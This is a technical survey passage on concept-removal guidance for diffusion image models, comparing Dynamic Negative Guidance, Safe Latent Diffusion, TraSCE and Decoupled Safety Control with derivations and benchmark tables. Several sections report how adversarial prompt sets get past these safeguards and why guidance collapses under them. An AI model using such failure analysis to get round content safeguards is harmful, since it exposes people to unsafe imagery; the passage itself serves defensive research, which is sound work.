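Koulischer and colleagues presented a repair, Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It puts the posterior odds back into the formula:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x) - \lambda_0\,\frac{P}{1-P}\,\left[s(x,c_-) - s(x)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability $P(c_- \mid x_t)$ at the current state, and $\lambda_0 = 1$ gives the exact correction. A diffusion model does not output $P$, so DNG estimates it while the image forms.

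The estimate begins with a prior, a guess at how common the unwanted content is. At each step the network makes its two usual predictions, with and without the negative prompt. Each prediction implies a Gaussian for the next state. The two Gaussians have different means, $\mu_-$ and $\mu$, and the same variance $g^2\delta$. Once the sampler has drawn the next state, Bayes' rule multiplies $P$ by the ratio of the two densities at that state. In logarithms,

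$$\log P_{t-\delta} = \log P_t - \frac{\|x_{t-\delta} - \mu_-\|^2 - \|x_{t-\delta} - \mu\|^2}{2g^2\delta}$$

If the new state is closer to the unwanted prediction than to the ordinary one, $P$ rises.

Suppose $P$ is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.30, the unwanted mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation of the step is 0.1. If the next state is 0.15, $\log P$ rises by 1, so $P$ becomes 0.27 and the weight increases from 0.11 to 0.37. If the next state is 0.35, $\log P$ falls by 3, and both $P$ and the weight drop to about 0.005. The update adds very little computation because guidance already requires both predictions.

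This calculation gives the probability of unwanted content conditional on the whole path so far, whereas the exact weight depends only on the current state. Koulischer and colleagues prove that the two are equal, because the noising process has no memory and is the same for every image. The equality holds for every path, including those that guidance has already altered. But Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that the proof assumes a perfect reversal of the noising process. Gaussian steps reverse it exactly only when they are infinitely small.

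The update is also circular, because the new $P$ depends on where the next step lands, which depends on the weight, which depends on $P$. DNG therefore computes each step with the most recent value of $P$ and updates $P$ afterward. This one-step lag also vanishes as the steps become smaller.

### Temperature, offset and clamps

In practice, the raw estimate falls too easily. The ordinary model can denoise any image fairly well, but a model of the unwanted content can be completely wrong about an image of something else. A single bad prediction can therefore reduce $P$ enormously, while good predictions increase it only a little. This imbalance arises because a probability can't exceed 1 but can get arbitrarily close to 0.

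Koulischer and colleagues make three adjustments. They multiply the difference of squared distances by a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, which they call the temperature, to damp the random fluctuations. They add a small offset $\eta$ that raises $P$ whenever the two predictions are similar. The update becomes

$$\log P_{t-\delta} = \log P_t - \frac{\tau\left(\|x_{t-\delta} - \mu_-\|^2 - \|x_{t-\delta} - \mu\|^2\right) - \eta}{2g^2\delta}$$

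Finally, they clamp $P$ between a minimum and a maximum so that it can neither vanish for good nor make the odds explode.

With $\tau = 0.2$, the value the paper recommends, evidence that should multiply $P$ by 1,000 multiplies it by only 4. The paper compensates for the smaller $P$ with a larger $\lambda_0$, around 5 for small images and between 12 and 27 in its figures for Stable Diffusion. With these changes, the weight still rises when the unwanted content seems to be forming and falls when it does not, but it no longer equals the posterior odds.

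A weight that depends on the state is also harder to control. When the weight is constant, a larger scale always changes the image more, but Koulischer and colleagues warn that in DNG a larger $\lambda_0$ may push the state away from the unwanted content at first, which reduces $P$ and weakens the later push. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025), which tracks a posterior to set the scale for ordinary prompts, describes a fixed scale as an open-loop controller and a scale that responds to the current state as a closed-loop one. That method also has to clamp its posterior, because in discrete steps the estimate can cross the value at which the scale becomes infinite.

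### Experiments where the right answer is known

Koulischer and colleagues first checked the estimate of $P$ on a one-dimensional mixture of bell curves, where $P$ can be computed exactly. They drew 100,000 samples without guidance, separated those that ended in the unwanted curve from the rest, and compared the average estimated and exact probabilities at every step. The two agreed closely in both groups. Sampling with the estimate at $\lambda_0 = 1$ then reproduced the mixture without the unwanted curve. They had chosen an unwanted curve well apart from the others, which makes $P$ easier to estimate.

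Takagi and Sugiyama ran a harder version in three dimensions. Their mixture has twelve bell curves, three of them unwanted, and they placed the curves at random in each of 50 trials. All methods took 100 steps and used exact scores, so errors in a trained network play no part. The leak in the table is the average probability that a sample belongs to the unwanted curves. The distance measures how far probability would have to move to turn the samples into draws from the nine curves that should remain.

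| Guidance | Leak | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Negative prompting, scale 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Negative prompting, scale 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| DNG, scale 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| DNG, scale 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Exact score of the target | 0.012 | 1.5 |

Negative prompting at scale 1 removes nearly all the unwanted samples, but its samples are almost six times as far from the target as unguided ones, because they crowd into a few of the nine remaining curves. A test that counted only unwanted samples would rank it above DNG at the same scale. DNG at scale 1 comes almost as close to the target as the exact score does, although it still produces about a fifth as many unwanted samples as no guidance does. Since the scores are exact, these must come from the finite steps and the estimate of $P$. Doubling DNG's scale removes most of the unwanted samples but increases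 the distance to what it was without guidance. Girsanov's formula also predicted that doubling the exact correction would give the same distance as applying none, although it measures distance differently.

Koulischer and colleagues next tested removing one class from the output of image models, using MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten equally common classes. For each removal, they used an unconditional model of the whole dataset and a second model trained only on the unwanted class. A classifier sorted the generated images by class. They measured safety by the share of images in the unwanted class, and diversity by the KL divergence from the ideal distribution, in which the unwanted class has no images and the others have equal shares. They also computed FID by comparing 10,240 generated images with the training images of the remaining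 classes.

This is a better test of conditioning than an attack success rate, because it also detects when a method favours some safe classes over others. DNG was compared over a range of guidance scales with negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that can switch its guidance on separately for each pixel. When hardly any unwanted images remained, DNG had the lowest KL divergence and the lowest FID for all four classes tested in each dataset. Safe Latent Diffusion could reach a better FID on CIFAR-10 when airplanes still made up about 3% of the images, down from 10%.

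Even DNG changed the proportions of the remaining digits when it removed zeros from MNIST, whereas the exact method would have preserved them. The model generated too many ones and sevens, which look least like a zero, and too few twos and fives, which look more like a zero. We would expect this pattern if the push away from the unwanted class were too strong or started too far from it.

### Egg, sausage and the view of a skyline

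Koulischer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 to test whether DNG turns off when there is nothing to remove. With ChatGPT's help, they wrote five prompts that make certain objects likely without naming them. A description of a classic British breakfast, for example, usually produces an egg. They paired each prompt with a related negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("The view of a skyline"). An ideal method would change the image only when the negative prompt is related.

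Koulischer and colleagues used CLIP to measure the similarity between guided and unguided images from the same starting noise, averaged over 32 images. Their score for a method is the similarity under the unrelated negative prompt minus the similarity under the related one, so higher is better. DNG scored higher than negative prompting on all five prompts, with an average of 0.052. The paper reports an average of 0.007 for negative prompting, although the five values it lists average 0.012. On the prompt for a medieval feast, negative prompting scored below zero, so the unrelated text changed the images more than the related text did. The unrelated text, "Kids playing football", removed all the people from the feast in one example. They suspect the word "Kids" caused this, so the text may not have been fully unrelated to the prompt.

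Koulischer and colleagues acknowledge most of the test's limits. They used only five prompts and tuned the temperature and offset for each one. They did not measure FID or use a detector to check whether the egg had disappeared, and a change in CLIP similarity shows only that the picture changed.

### A larger test on adversarial prompts

*Concept Removal Guidance* supplies much of the missing evidence by comparing both methods on collections of adversarial prompts for nudity, using a seven-term negative prompt and the usual NudeNet threshold. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. Both quality measures use 1,000 harmless captions. The FID compares guided images with the unguided model's images instead of photographs, which makes it more relevant to whether a method preserves the model's distribution.

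| Model | Guidance | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | None | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | 31.10 | – |
| SD 1.4 | Negative prompt | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 30.49 | 51.7 |
| SD 1.4 | DNG | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 30.79 | 56.0 |
| SDXL | None | 74.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 32.13 | – |
| SDXL | Negative prompt | 20.5 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 31.71 | 44.8 |
| SDXL | DNG | 14.6 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 31.52 | 50.3 |
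| SD 3 | None | 67.5 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 31.90 | – |
| SD 3 | Negative prompt | 13.9 | 20.4 | 9.0 | 31.72 | 35.8 |
| SD 3 | DNG | 13.2 | 18.3 | 2.4 | 31.78 | 34.1 |

DNG is at least as safe as negative prompting in every column, but it does not clearly preserve harmless images better. Its FID is worse than that of constant-weight negative prompting on two of the three models, SD 1.4 and SDXL, which is surprising for a method that should barely change a harmless image. An FID computed from only 1,000 images can be far above zero even when both sets come from the same model, so the ranking is more informative than the values themselves.

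When the target was an artist's style, DNG again removed more of the unwanted concept than negative prompting but did more damage to the others. *Concept Removal Guidance* tested how well each method removed Van Gogh's style by asking 30 people to name the painter whose style they saw. They still recognised Van Gogh in 37.6% of the images with negative prompting and 30.4% with DNG. For the other painters, whose styles should have stayed, they answered correctly for 81.6% with negative prompting and 72.4% with DNG, compared with 80.3% without guidance.

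These results depend heavily on tuning. The version of DNG in the table uses a temperature of 1.5, whereas the original experiments used 0.2 and the correct value is 1. On SD 1.4, a temperature of 0.5 left attack success rates of 51.7% on P4D and 72.8% on MMA-Diffusion. Increasing $\lambda_0$ from 1 to 10 at that temperature raised them to 64.2% and 87.6%, which fits the warning that a stronger push can switch itself off. With the temperature and $\lambda_0$ both at 1, the setting closest to the derivation, DNG's attack success rate was practically the same as negative prompting's on P4D (33.1%), higher on UnlearnDiffAtk (29.6%) and lower on MMA-Diffusion (25.6%).

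Higher temperatures are safer but often leave harmless images blurred or oversaturated. Lowering the cap on the weight from 100 to 50 reduced FID from 56.0 to 53.7 but raised the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 13.9% to 39.1%. Some runs evidently need very large weights, as the exact formula predicts for states that are almost certain to produce unsafe images.

*Concept Removal Guidance* replaces the posterior odds with an estimate of how strongly the current prediction expresses the unwanted concept. The method leaves the prediction alone when this estimate is below a threshold, and otherwise pushes it away from the concept in proportion to the excess. On SD 1.4 this cut the attack success rate on P4D to 2.6% with an FID of 36.1, though DNG remained slightly better on MMA-Diffusion. The method is derived by finding the smallest change to the prediction at each step that meets the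 threshold. This derivation does not specify the distribution of the finished images, so better scores on both measures do not make the method a closer approximation to conditioning.

Takagi and Sugiyama compared these methods against an approximation of the correct result. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a prompt for a painting of a café terrace at night, which often produces Van Gogh's style, and treated that style as unwanted. For the reference set, they generated 8,192 images without guidance and kept the quarter that a style detector rated least like Van Gogh. This is close to rejection sampling, so FID against these images measures distance from the model's own restricted distribution. Negative prompting reduced the unwanted style only at an FID above 80. DNG did much better and matched Safe Latent Diffusion at its best settings, but stronger guidance only increased its FID. Takagi and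 Sugiyama's own method, which reweights many runs together, reached an FID of 28.1 with about as little of the style as the filtered images.

### The wrong starting probability

The gap between the clean results on mixtures and the erratic ones on prompts has at least two causes. The first concerns which prediction to move away from. When the user has supplied a prompt $c_+$, the exact formula needs the prediction for images that match both $c_+$ and $c_-$, such as a British breakfast that includes an egg. Koulischer and colleagues used the prediction for $c_-$ alone. *Concept Removal Guidance* found that this brought limited gains and replaced it with a combination of scores:

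$$s(x,c_+,c_-) \approx s(x,c_+) + s(x,c_-) - s(x)$$

The approximation would be exact if the prompt and the unwanted concept were independent given the noisy image, but an attacker writes an adversarial prompt to make them dependent.

The second cause is the prior. The correct starting value of $P$ for a given prompt is the share of that prompt's images that are unsafe. The exact $P$ is this prior multiplied by a likelihood ratio, and since $P$ cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the true prior. If 95% of a prompt's images are unsafe, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.05. The prediction for an unsafe image from this prompt is then almost the same as the prompt's ordinary prediction, so nothing during the run can give strong evidence that the image is unsafe, and $P$ has to start high.

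*Concept Removal Guidance* starts DNG with a prior of 0.1 for every prompt. With perfect predictions and a temperature of 1, $P$ could never rise above 0.105 for such a prompt, nor the weight above 0.12, although the correct weight at the start is 19. The paper reports that $P$ stays low and attributes this to the vagueness of concepts described in words. That may contribute, but a prior that is far too small would keep $P$ low even for a perfectly defined concept. A high temperature and an offset can compensate, but they also cause strong pushes on harmless prompts, whose true prior is close to zero.

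The class-removal experiments have the same problem in a milder form. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the dataset, but Koulischer and colleagues set the prior to 0.01. With their temperature of 0.2, perfect evidence could raise $P$ to at most 0.016. Apart from the clamps, any higher value must come from the offset, which contains no information about the image except that the two predictions are not too different. On MNIST they used 0.25 for classes that also make up about a tenth of the data. An operator can set the prior correctly when the classes are known. For an open-ended prompt, the operator would first have to generate several complete images and check them with a detector, which would use up some of the time guidance was meant to save.

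### How much of the exact answer remains

Unlike negative prompting, DNG has a well-defined target distribution. For a prompt $c_+$ and an unwanted concept $c_-$, the target is $p(x \mid c_+)\,[1 - P(c_- \mid x)]$, normalized. If every finished image is either safe or unsafe, this is the model's own distribution for the prompt, restricted to safe images. If the concept is a matter of degree, the target weights a borderline image by the probability that it does not show the concept. An image with a 30% chance of counting as nude therefore keeps 70% of its original density, before normalization. Whether that is acceptable is a policy decision. A detector with a threshold would instead keep or reject each image entirely.

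The excluded content is still whatever the network associates with a phrase that someone has to choose in advance. To avoid fixing the phrase beforehand, *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which can describe pictures, to inspect the partly formed image and write the negative prompt during generation. This may catch content that nobody anticipated, but the excluded content then varies from one image to the next.

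According to Takagi and Sugiyama, DNG reaches its target when the scores are exact, the steps are infinitely small and $\lambda_0 = 1$. Koulischer and colleagues write that a larger $\lambda_0$ would sample from $p(x)\,[1 - P(c_- \mid x)]^{\lambda_0}$, but this does not follow in general, for the same reason that a scaled h-transform misses its target. The derivation also assumes that the prior and the prediction for $c_-$ are correct. The published experiments on images use trained networks and a limited number of steps, so they do not meet the first two conditions. Some runs in *Concept Removal Guidance* set $\lambda_0 = 1$, but they add an offset, and most of them use a temperature other than 1. Takagi and Sugiyama add that no bound is known for the error in the estimated posterior, so good results on one set of prompts do not guarantee good results on another.

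DNG also requires a sampler that adds noise, because its update divides by the variance of each step, which is zero in a deterministic sampler. *Concept Removal Guidance* omits DNG from its comparison on one deterministic sampler, DPM-Solver++. Negative prompting can still be used unchanged on that sampler, where it let through 29.8% of the P4D prompts and 59.8% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

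## Safe Latent Diffusion, TraSCE and Decoupled Safety Control: gated steering

Dynamic Negative Guidance requires a prior and must track the evidence over the whole run. The gap between the network's prediction for the user's prompt and its prediction for the unsafe concept is easier to compute and is available at every step. Safe Latent Diffusion, TraSCE and Decoupled Safety Control use comparisons of this kind as a gate that switches steering on or off or changes its strength.

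Rearranging the mixture formula for the denoiser shows what the gap can reveal:

$$D - D_{\text{unsafe}} = h\,\left(D_{\text{safe}} - D_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

The gap is the probability of a safe ending times the distance between the safe and unsafe predictions. A small gap can therefore mean either that the image will probably be unsafe or that safe and unsafe images hardly differ at this noise level.

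In the two-point example the distance is always 2, so the gap is $2h$. Suppose the fixed weight of 0.68 is applied only where the gap is below 1.5. At $x = +1$ the gap is 1.93, so the gate stays closed and the weight no longer pushes the prediction past the data. At $x = -0.5$ and $x = -2$ the gate opens, so the guidance is the same as without the gate, exact at $-0.5$ but far too weak at $-2$. Gating a constant weight therefore avoids unnecessary guidance in safe states but does not strengthen the guidance where the danger is greatest.

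### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

The oldest of the three methods comes from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. At each step the network makes three predictions of the noise: $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for an empty prompt, $\epsilon_p$ for the user's prompt and $\epsilon_u$ for a text that describes unsafe content. A noise prediction differs from a score only by the factor $-1/\sigma_t$, so the guidance formulas keep their form. The unsafe text is a list of twenty terms, from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft" and "cruelty". The sampler uses

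$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \lambda\,\left[\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - m \odot (\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing)\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each element of the latent has its own weight. With $d = \epsilon_p - \epsilon_u$, a safety scale $K$ and a threshold $\theta$, the weight of element $i$ is

$$m_i = \begin{cases} \min(1, K|d_i|) & \text{if } d_i < \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

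The paper's printed formula takes the larger of 1 and $K|d_i|$, but its text describes clipping the weight at 1, which requires the smaller.

At the medium setting, $K$ is 1,000 and $\theta$ is 0.01. An element with $d_i = -0.5$ gets the full weight of 1, and an element with $d_i = +0.5$ gets none, although both are equally far from the unsafe prediction. The test depends on the sign of the difference, but the sign of a single number in a latent doesn't indicate whether the image is safe. In an interview with Computer Vision News (*Safe Latent Diffusion*, 2023), the researchers described the method as drawing a circle around the unsafe concept and keeping the image out of it. The formula instead divides each coordinate at a threshold and pushes every value on one side, however far it is from the unsafe prediction.

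A warm-up and a momentum term also control the timing. The sampler applies no safety guidance during the warm-up, which lasts up to 20 steps, so that the image's composition can form undisturbed. Momentum then adds a running average of earlier pushes to the current one. With a momentum scale of 0.5, a constant push grows toward twice its size. The average builds up even during the warm-up, so the first push applied already reflects earlier steps. The exact correction, by contrast, depends only on the current state.

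### Whether the weight runs the wrong way

Kim and colleagues criticise this weight, which they describe as proportional to the size of the difference between the two predictions. A large difference suggests that the image is safe, so the weight would increase as the danger decreases, whereas the posterior odds would decrease.

The remark is correct for $K|d_i|$ alone, but it leaves out the clipping and the threshold. A standard latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 elements. If the differences $d_i$ are normally distributed around zero, the average weight at the medium setting is 0.55 when the overall gap (the Euclidean length of $d$) is 10, 0.85 when it is 1, 0.55 when it is 0.1, and 0.06 when it is 0.01. As the two predictions approach each other, the weight first rises, as it should, because more elements drop below the threshold, and it falls only when the predictions almost coincide.

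The range of the weight is a more serious problem. Even when the predictions are far apart, about half of the elements are still pushed at full strength, so harmless images change too. At the other extreme, the weight cannot exceed 1, or 7.5 when multiplied by a typical guidance scale, while the posterior odds have no upper limit.

### The I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues also built a test collection called I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which many later papers use. They searched Lexica, a public archive of images and the prompts behind them, with 26 keywords for seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts. An automatic tool for detecting toxic language flagged only 1.5%, so a word filter would miss nearly all of them.

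They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two detectors flagged it: NudeNet, restricted to exposed genitalia, or Q16, a classifier trained on people's moral ratings of pictures. The FID in the table comes from harmless COCO captions.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale $K$ | Threshold $\theta$ | Momentum scale | Inappropriate images on I2P | FID |
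|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.8 |

Much of the remaining 9% may be false alarms, since Schramowski and colleagues put Q16's false-positive rate at about 9%. They found that for nude content, the medium setting tends to add a bikini, while the stronger settings tend to add something closer to a dress. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the medium scale, warm-up and threshold values as the defaults in its widely used software.

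Plain negative prompting with the same unsafe text left 18% of the images inappropriate. The paper concludes that negative prompting is less effective than its own method, but only the strong and maximum settings did better. The maximum setting uses a threshold so high that nearly every gate stays open, and the paper notes that its images often change about as much as those from negative prompting. Most of the extra safety seems to come from stronger guidance that starts earlier, with less gating.

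In a study of image quality, people compared pairs of images made with and without guidance, and 62% to 64% of their judgments rated the guided image as equal or better. The paper describes this as a slight preference for guided images, but the figure includes answers of "indifferent". It would also be about 63% if a quarter of the answers were ties and the rest were evenly split.

Schramowski and colleagues generated images from prompts such as "japanese body" for 50 countries. More than 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, against an average of 35%. The strong setting reduced this to 12% for Japan and 9% on average. Schramowski told Computer Vision News that they could avoid nudity completely only by moving strongly away from the prompt. Similarly, the exact weight starts high when most of a prompt's images are unsafe.

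### Several harms in one direction

Safe Latent Diffusion puts all seven harm categories into one text, which gives a single direction to avoid. *When Safety Collides* (2026) argues that different harms call for different directions and that merging them can weaken the protection. Reducing one kind of harm may even increase another, which the paper calls a harmful conflict. Its supplement computes a direction for each category by subtracting the noise prediction for the prompt from the one for the harm. These directions stay separate at all the noise levels and for all the prompts examined.

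Merging harm directions by averaging them can weaken the push away from a harm or even reverse it. The average of seven perpendicular directions of equal length keeps only a seventh of the push along each. If two of three directions each have a cosine of $-0.8$ with the third, the average of all three has a negative component along the third, so pushing away from the average moves the image toward the third harm.

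The paper's remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance, corrects for one category of harm at each step. It compares the direction of each harm with the direction in which the prompt steers the image, then corrects only along the harm direction that matches best.

Exact conditioning does not have this conflict. Suppose that every unsafe image belongs to exactly one category $k$, and let $u_k$ be the probability that the current state ends there. The mixture formula gives

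$$D_{\text{safe}} - D = \sum_k \frac{u_k}{h}\,\left(D - D_k\right)$$

Each category gets its own weight, and a harm that is not developing in the image gets almost no weight. Choosing a single category is nearly right when one probability is much larger than the others, but it can fail for an image that is becoming both violent and sexual. A match in direction is also only a rough substitute for a probability.

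It is less clear how often merging causes problems in practice. In the original I2P test, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced harmful content in all seven categories with one merged text. But an average over many prompts can hide conflicts on individual prompts, and a separate correction for each harm might have reduced all of them further.

### TraSCE and guidance collapse

Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, start from a failure of ordinary negative prompting, which they call guidance collapse. Their method is TraSCE, short for Trajectory Steering for Concept Suppression, and they revised it in 2026. The two-prediction form of negative prompting uses $\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_u + \lambda\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u)$. Subtracting $\epsilon_u$ and taking lengths gives

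$$\|\tilde{\epsilon} - \epsilon_u\| = \lambda\,\|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u\| = \lambda\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap. The repulsion from the unsafe prediction is the guidance scale times the gap. When the two predictions agree it vanishes, and the sampler follows the negative prompt itself, drawing exactly what the operator wanted to exclude.

The exact correction avoids this collapse because its weight grows as the gap shrinks. The gap is proportional to $h$ and the posterior odds are $(1-h)/h$, so their product is proportional to $1-h$ and is largest when an unsafe ending is certain. Increasing a constant scale does not have the same effect. On one set of adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, raising the scale from 7.5 to 20 increased the attack success rate against negative prompting from 28.4% to 49.5%. Jain and colleagues explain that the gap never reaches zero, so a larger scale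 amplifies the adversarial prompt's remaining influence.

They measured the gap at every step and found it below 1 in 39% of measurements for adversarial prompts and 10% for harmless ones. The difference supports their account, but a single small gap is weak evidence of an attack. If one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, a gap below 1 would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to only about 4%. *Concept Removal Guidance* objects that similarity-based methods like this ignore the evidence that builds up as the image forms.

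TraSCE's first change is to replace the starting point of the formula with the prediction for an empty prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \lambda\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u)$$

When the gap closes, the sampler now falls back on $\epsilon_\varnothing$, which depends on neither text. Jain and colleagues take this formula from earlier work on combining prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion reduces to it when every weight is 1 and there is no momentum. The fallback is much better than the unsafe prediction, but it discards the user's request. An unconditional model can generate any picture, including some unsafe ones, whereas exact conditioning would return safe images that match the prompt.

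The second change is a gradient step on the noisy latent:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \eta\,\nabla_{x_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the step and $\rho$ sets the width of the gate. The gradient contains the factor $\exp(-\Delta^2/2\rho^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the predictions. With $\rho = 1$, the value used for nudity, this factor is 0.61 at a gap of 1 and 0.01 at a gap of 3, so the step hardly affects states where the predictions are far apart.

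The step shrinks the gap. Jain and colleagues do this deliberately to cause the collapse for adversarial prompts, so that the sampler falls back on the empty prompt. In the two-point example, however, the gap is proportional to $h$, so shrinking it moves the state toward the unsafe point, whereas the h-transform moves it away. The method then has to rely on the fallback to make the image safe.

The paper's ablation suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The table gives attack success rates for nudity on three Ring-A-Bell sets (K77, K38 and K16) of 95 prompts each. It also gives FID on harmless captions, which is 16.7 without any safeguard.

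| Starting point | Gradient step | K77 | K38 | K16 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prediction | No | 17.9% | 28.4% | 34.7% | 18.3 |
| Unsafe prediction | Yes | 10.6% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 18.5 |
| Empty prompt | No | 4.2% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 18.6 |
| Empty prompt | Yes | 1.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 17.4 |

The gradient step reduced the attack success rate even when the unsafe prediction was the starting point, by more than half on two of the sets. A smaller gap should bring the sampler closer to the unsafe content in that case, so the step must help in some way other than triggering the fallback, perhaps by disturbing the route that the adversarial prompt depends on. The full method had only one or two failures per set. Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting failed on 88.4% of the K38 prompts, about as often as the unprotected model.

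TraSCE degrades harmless images because only its gradient step has a gate. The term $\lambda(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u)$ acts on every prompt at every step. Jain and colleagues tested the effect by suppressing one of ten kinds of object, such as garbage trucks, and prompting for the other nine. An image classifier recognised the other objects in 78.2% of the images without suppression, 56.9% with negative prompting and 55.8% with TraSCE. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from the ungated term, which exact conditioning would not apply to a picture of a church or a golf ball.

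A stricter gate might avoid some of this damage. Jain and colleagues also tried a hard switch that uses ordinary guidance when the gap is above a threshold and the new formula, without the gradient step, when it is below. With a threshold of 1.5, the attack success rate on K38 was 8.4% and FID was 16.5, both better than when the formula was always applied. A threshold of 3 brought the rate to zero but worsened FID to 25.2. Since the formula without a gate gave an FID of 18.6, the abrupt switching probably caused some of that damage. They prefer the smooth gate, which balances the two measures better.

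TraSCE is less effective on concepts that are hard to define. On adversarial prompts for violence, it reduced the attack success rate from 94.8% with negative prompting to 50.0%, though Jain and colleagues call these figures only indicative because the detector is unreliable for violence. TraSCE also takes 14.3 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 for negative prompting, mainly because its gradient step differentiates through the network.

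### The five stages of Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control*, from October 2026, adds a correction to an existing safeguard such as Safe Latent Diffusion. The paper criticizes the usual practice of using one unsafe text to define what to avoid, signal danger, set the direction of the push and determine how long it lasts. The method splits these tasks into five stages, which it repeats at every step.

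The first stage collects evidence from predictions the safeguard has already made. In Safe Latent Diffusion, the evidence about unsafe content is $d^- = \epsilon_p - \epsilon_u$, and the evidence for the harmless part of the prompt is $d^+ = \epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing$.

The second stage turns the evidence into what the paper calls a control state. For a candidate correction $g$ and a direction $k$ that preserves the prompt, it computes

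$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(g, d^-)\right), \quad \kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(k, d^+)\right), \quad \eta = \max(0, \cos(g, k))$$

The number $\pi$ stands for unsafe pressure, $\kappa$ for the need to preserve the prompt, and $\eta$ for the overlap between suppressing and preserving. A fourth number gives the share of the latent the correction would act on.

Next, the method chooses a route. It can suppress the unsafe content directly, suppress it while protecting the prompt, or release, which means adding nothing to the safeguard. A suppressing route qualifies only if $\kappa$ is at least 0.80, $\eta$ is at most 0.56 and the correction covers at least 8% of the latent. Expressed as angles, the first two thresholds require $k$ to lie within about 53 degrees of the harmless evidence and $g$ to lie at least 56 degrees from $k$. The method takes the qualifying route with the highest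 $\pi$ and releases if neither qualifies.

The fourth stage builds the update. Direct suppression uses $g$, limited to the relevant part of the latent. The protective route also subtracts some or all of the component along $k$. The last stage scales the update by a multiplier, which is limited to between 0.98 and 1.28 for Safe Latent Diffusion. After 72% of the steps, the update fades until 15% of it remains.

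These rules respond to the state, but they use a cosine, which depends only on the direction of $d^-$ and discards its length. The formula for the gap shows that this length reflects the probability of a safe ending, so two states with very different chances of ending badly can have the same unsafe pressure. The size of the correction also varies little. In runs on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, its average length rose from 1.13 in the quarter of cases with the lowest unsafe pressure to 2.01 in the quarter with the highest, while posterior odds can vary by a factor of thousands.

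Still, the method clearly improves the safeguards it is attached to. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, it cut the attack success rate of Safe Latent Diffusion from 88.1% to 16.9%. Five doctoral students who did not know which method had produced each image judged 15.3% unsafe, so the gain is not an artifact of NudeNet's errors. FID on harmless captions improved from 36.5 to 32.7. The method evidently corrects harmless images as well, because FID would not have changed if it had always applied release on harmless prompts.

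In an ablation, attaching all five stages to SAFREE, a safeguard that filters the encoded prompt, reduced the attack success rate from 60.1% to 16.7%. Returning any one stage to SAFREE's default raised the rate to between 39.4% and 49.2%. The last stage, which contains the fixed fade-out schedule, mattered most. The five increases add up to about three times the total reduction, so the stages depend strongly on one another and these figures do not isolate what each contributes.

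### In what sense this is control

The method is control in the everyday engineering sense because it measures the current state and chooses an action by a rule. Control theory usually also requires a model of how actions change later states and a quantity for the controller to minimise or keep within limits. The h-transform has both, since it is the least-energy push that makes every run of the reverse process end safely. *Decoupled Safety Control* aims to suppress unsafe content while preserving the rest of the prompt, but assigns no numerical penalty for failing at either. It does not predict how a correction will affect later steps, and its thresholds come from calibration data. The paper states that it claims no formal theoretical results.

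All three methods exclude whatever the network associates with an unsafe text, but none specifies the distribution that its finished images should follow. Without a target distribution, one cannot bound the error. Jain and colleagues prove exact statements, but only about the prediction at a single step.

Safe Latent Diffusion outperformed negative prompting in Takagi and Sugiyama's comparison, which suggests that a method may still come closer to conditioning when its push depends on the current state.

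## Safe Denoiser and Shielded Diffusion: keeping away from example images

Negative prompts and gated steering require someone to describe the unwanted content in words, and the description can fail to cover it. The MMA-Diffusion prompts produce nudity without naming it, and a model may copy a painter whom nobody has mentioned. Kim and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings" and got Barbie in the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. When they supplied four versions of the painting as a negation set, meaning a collection of examples to avoid, the model still produced Barbie but without Munch's style.

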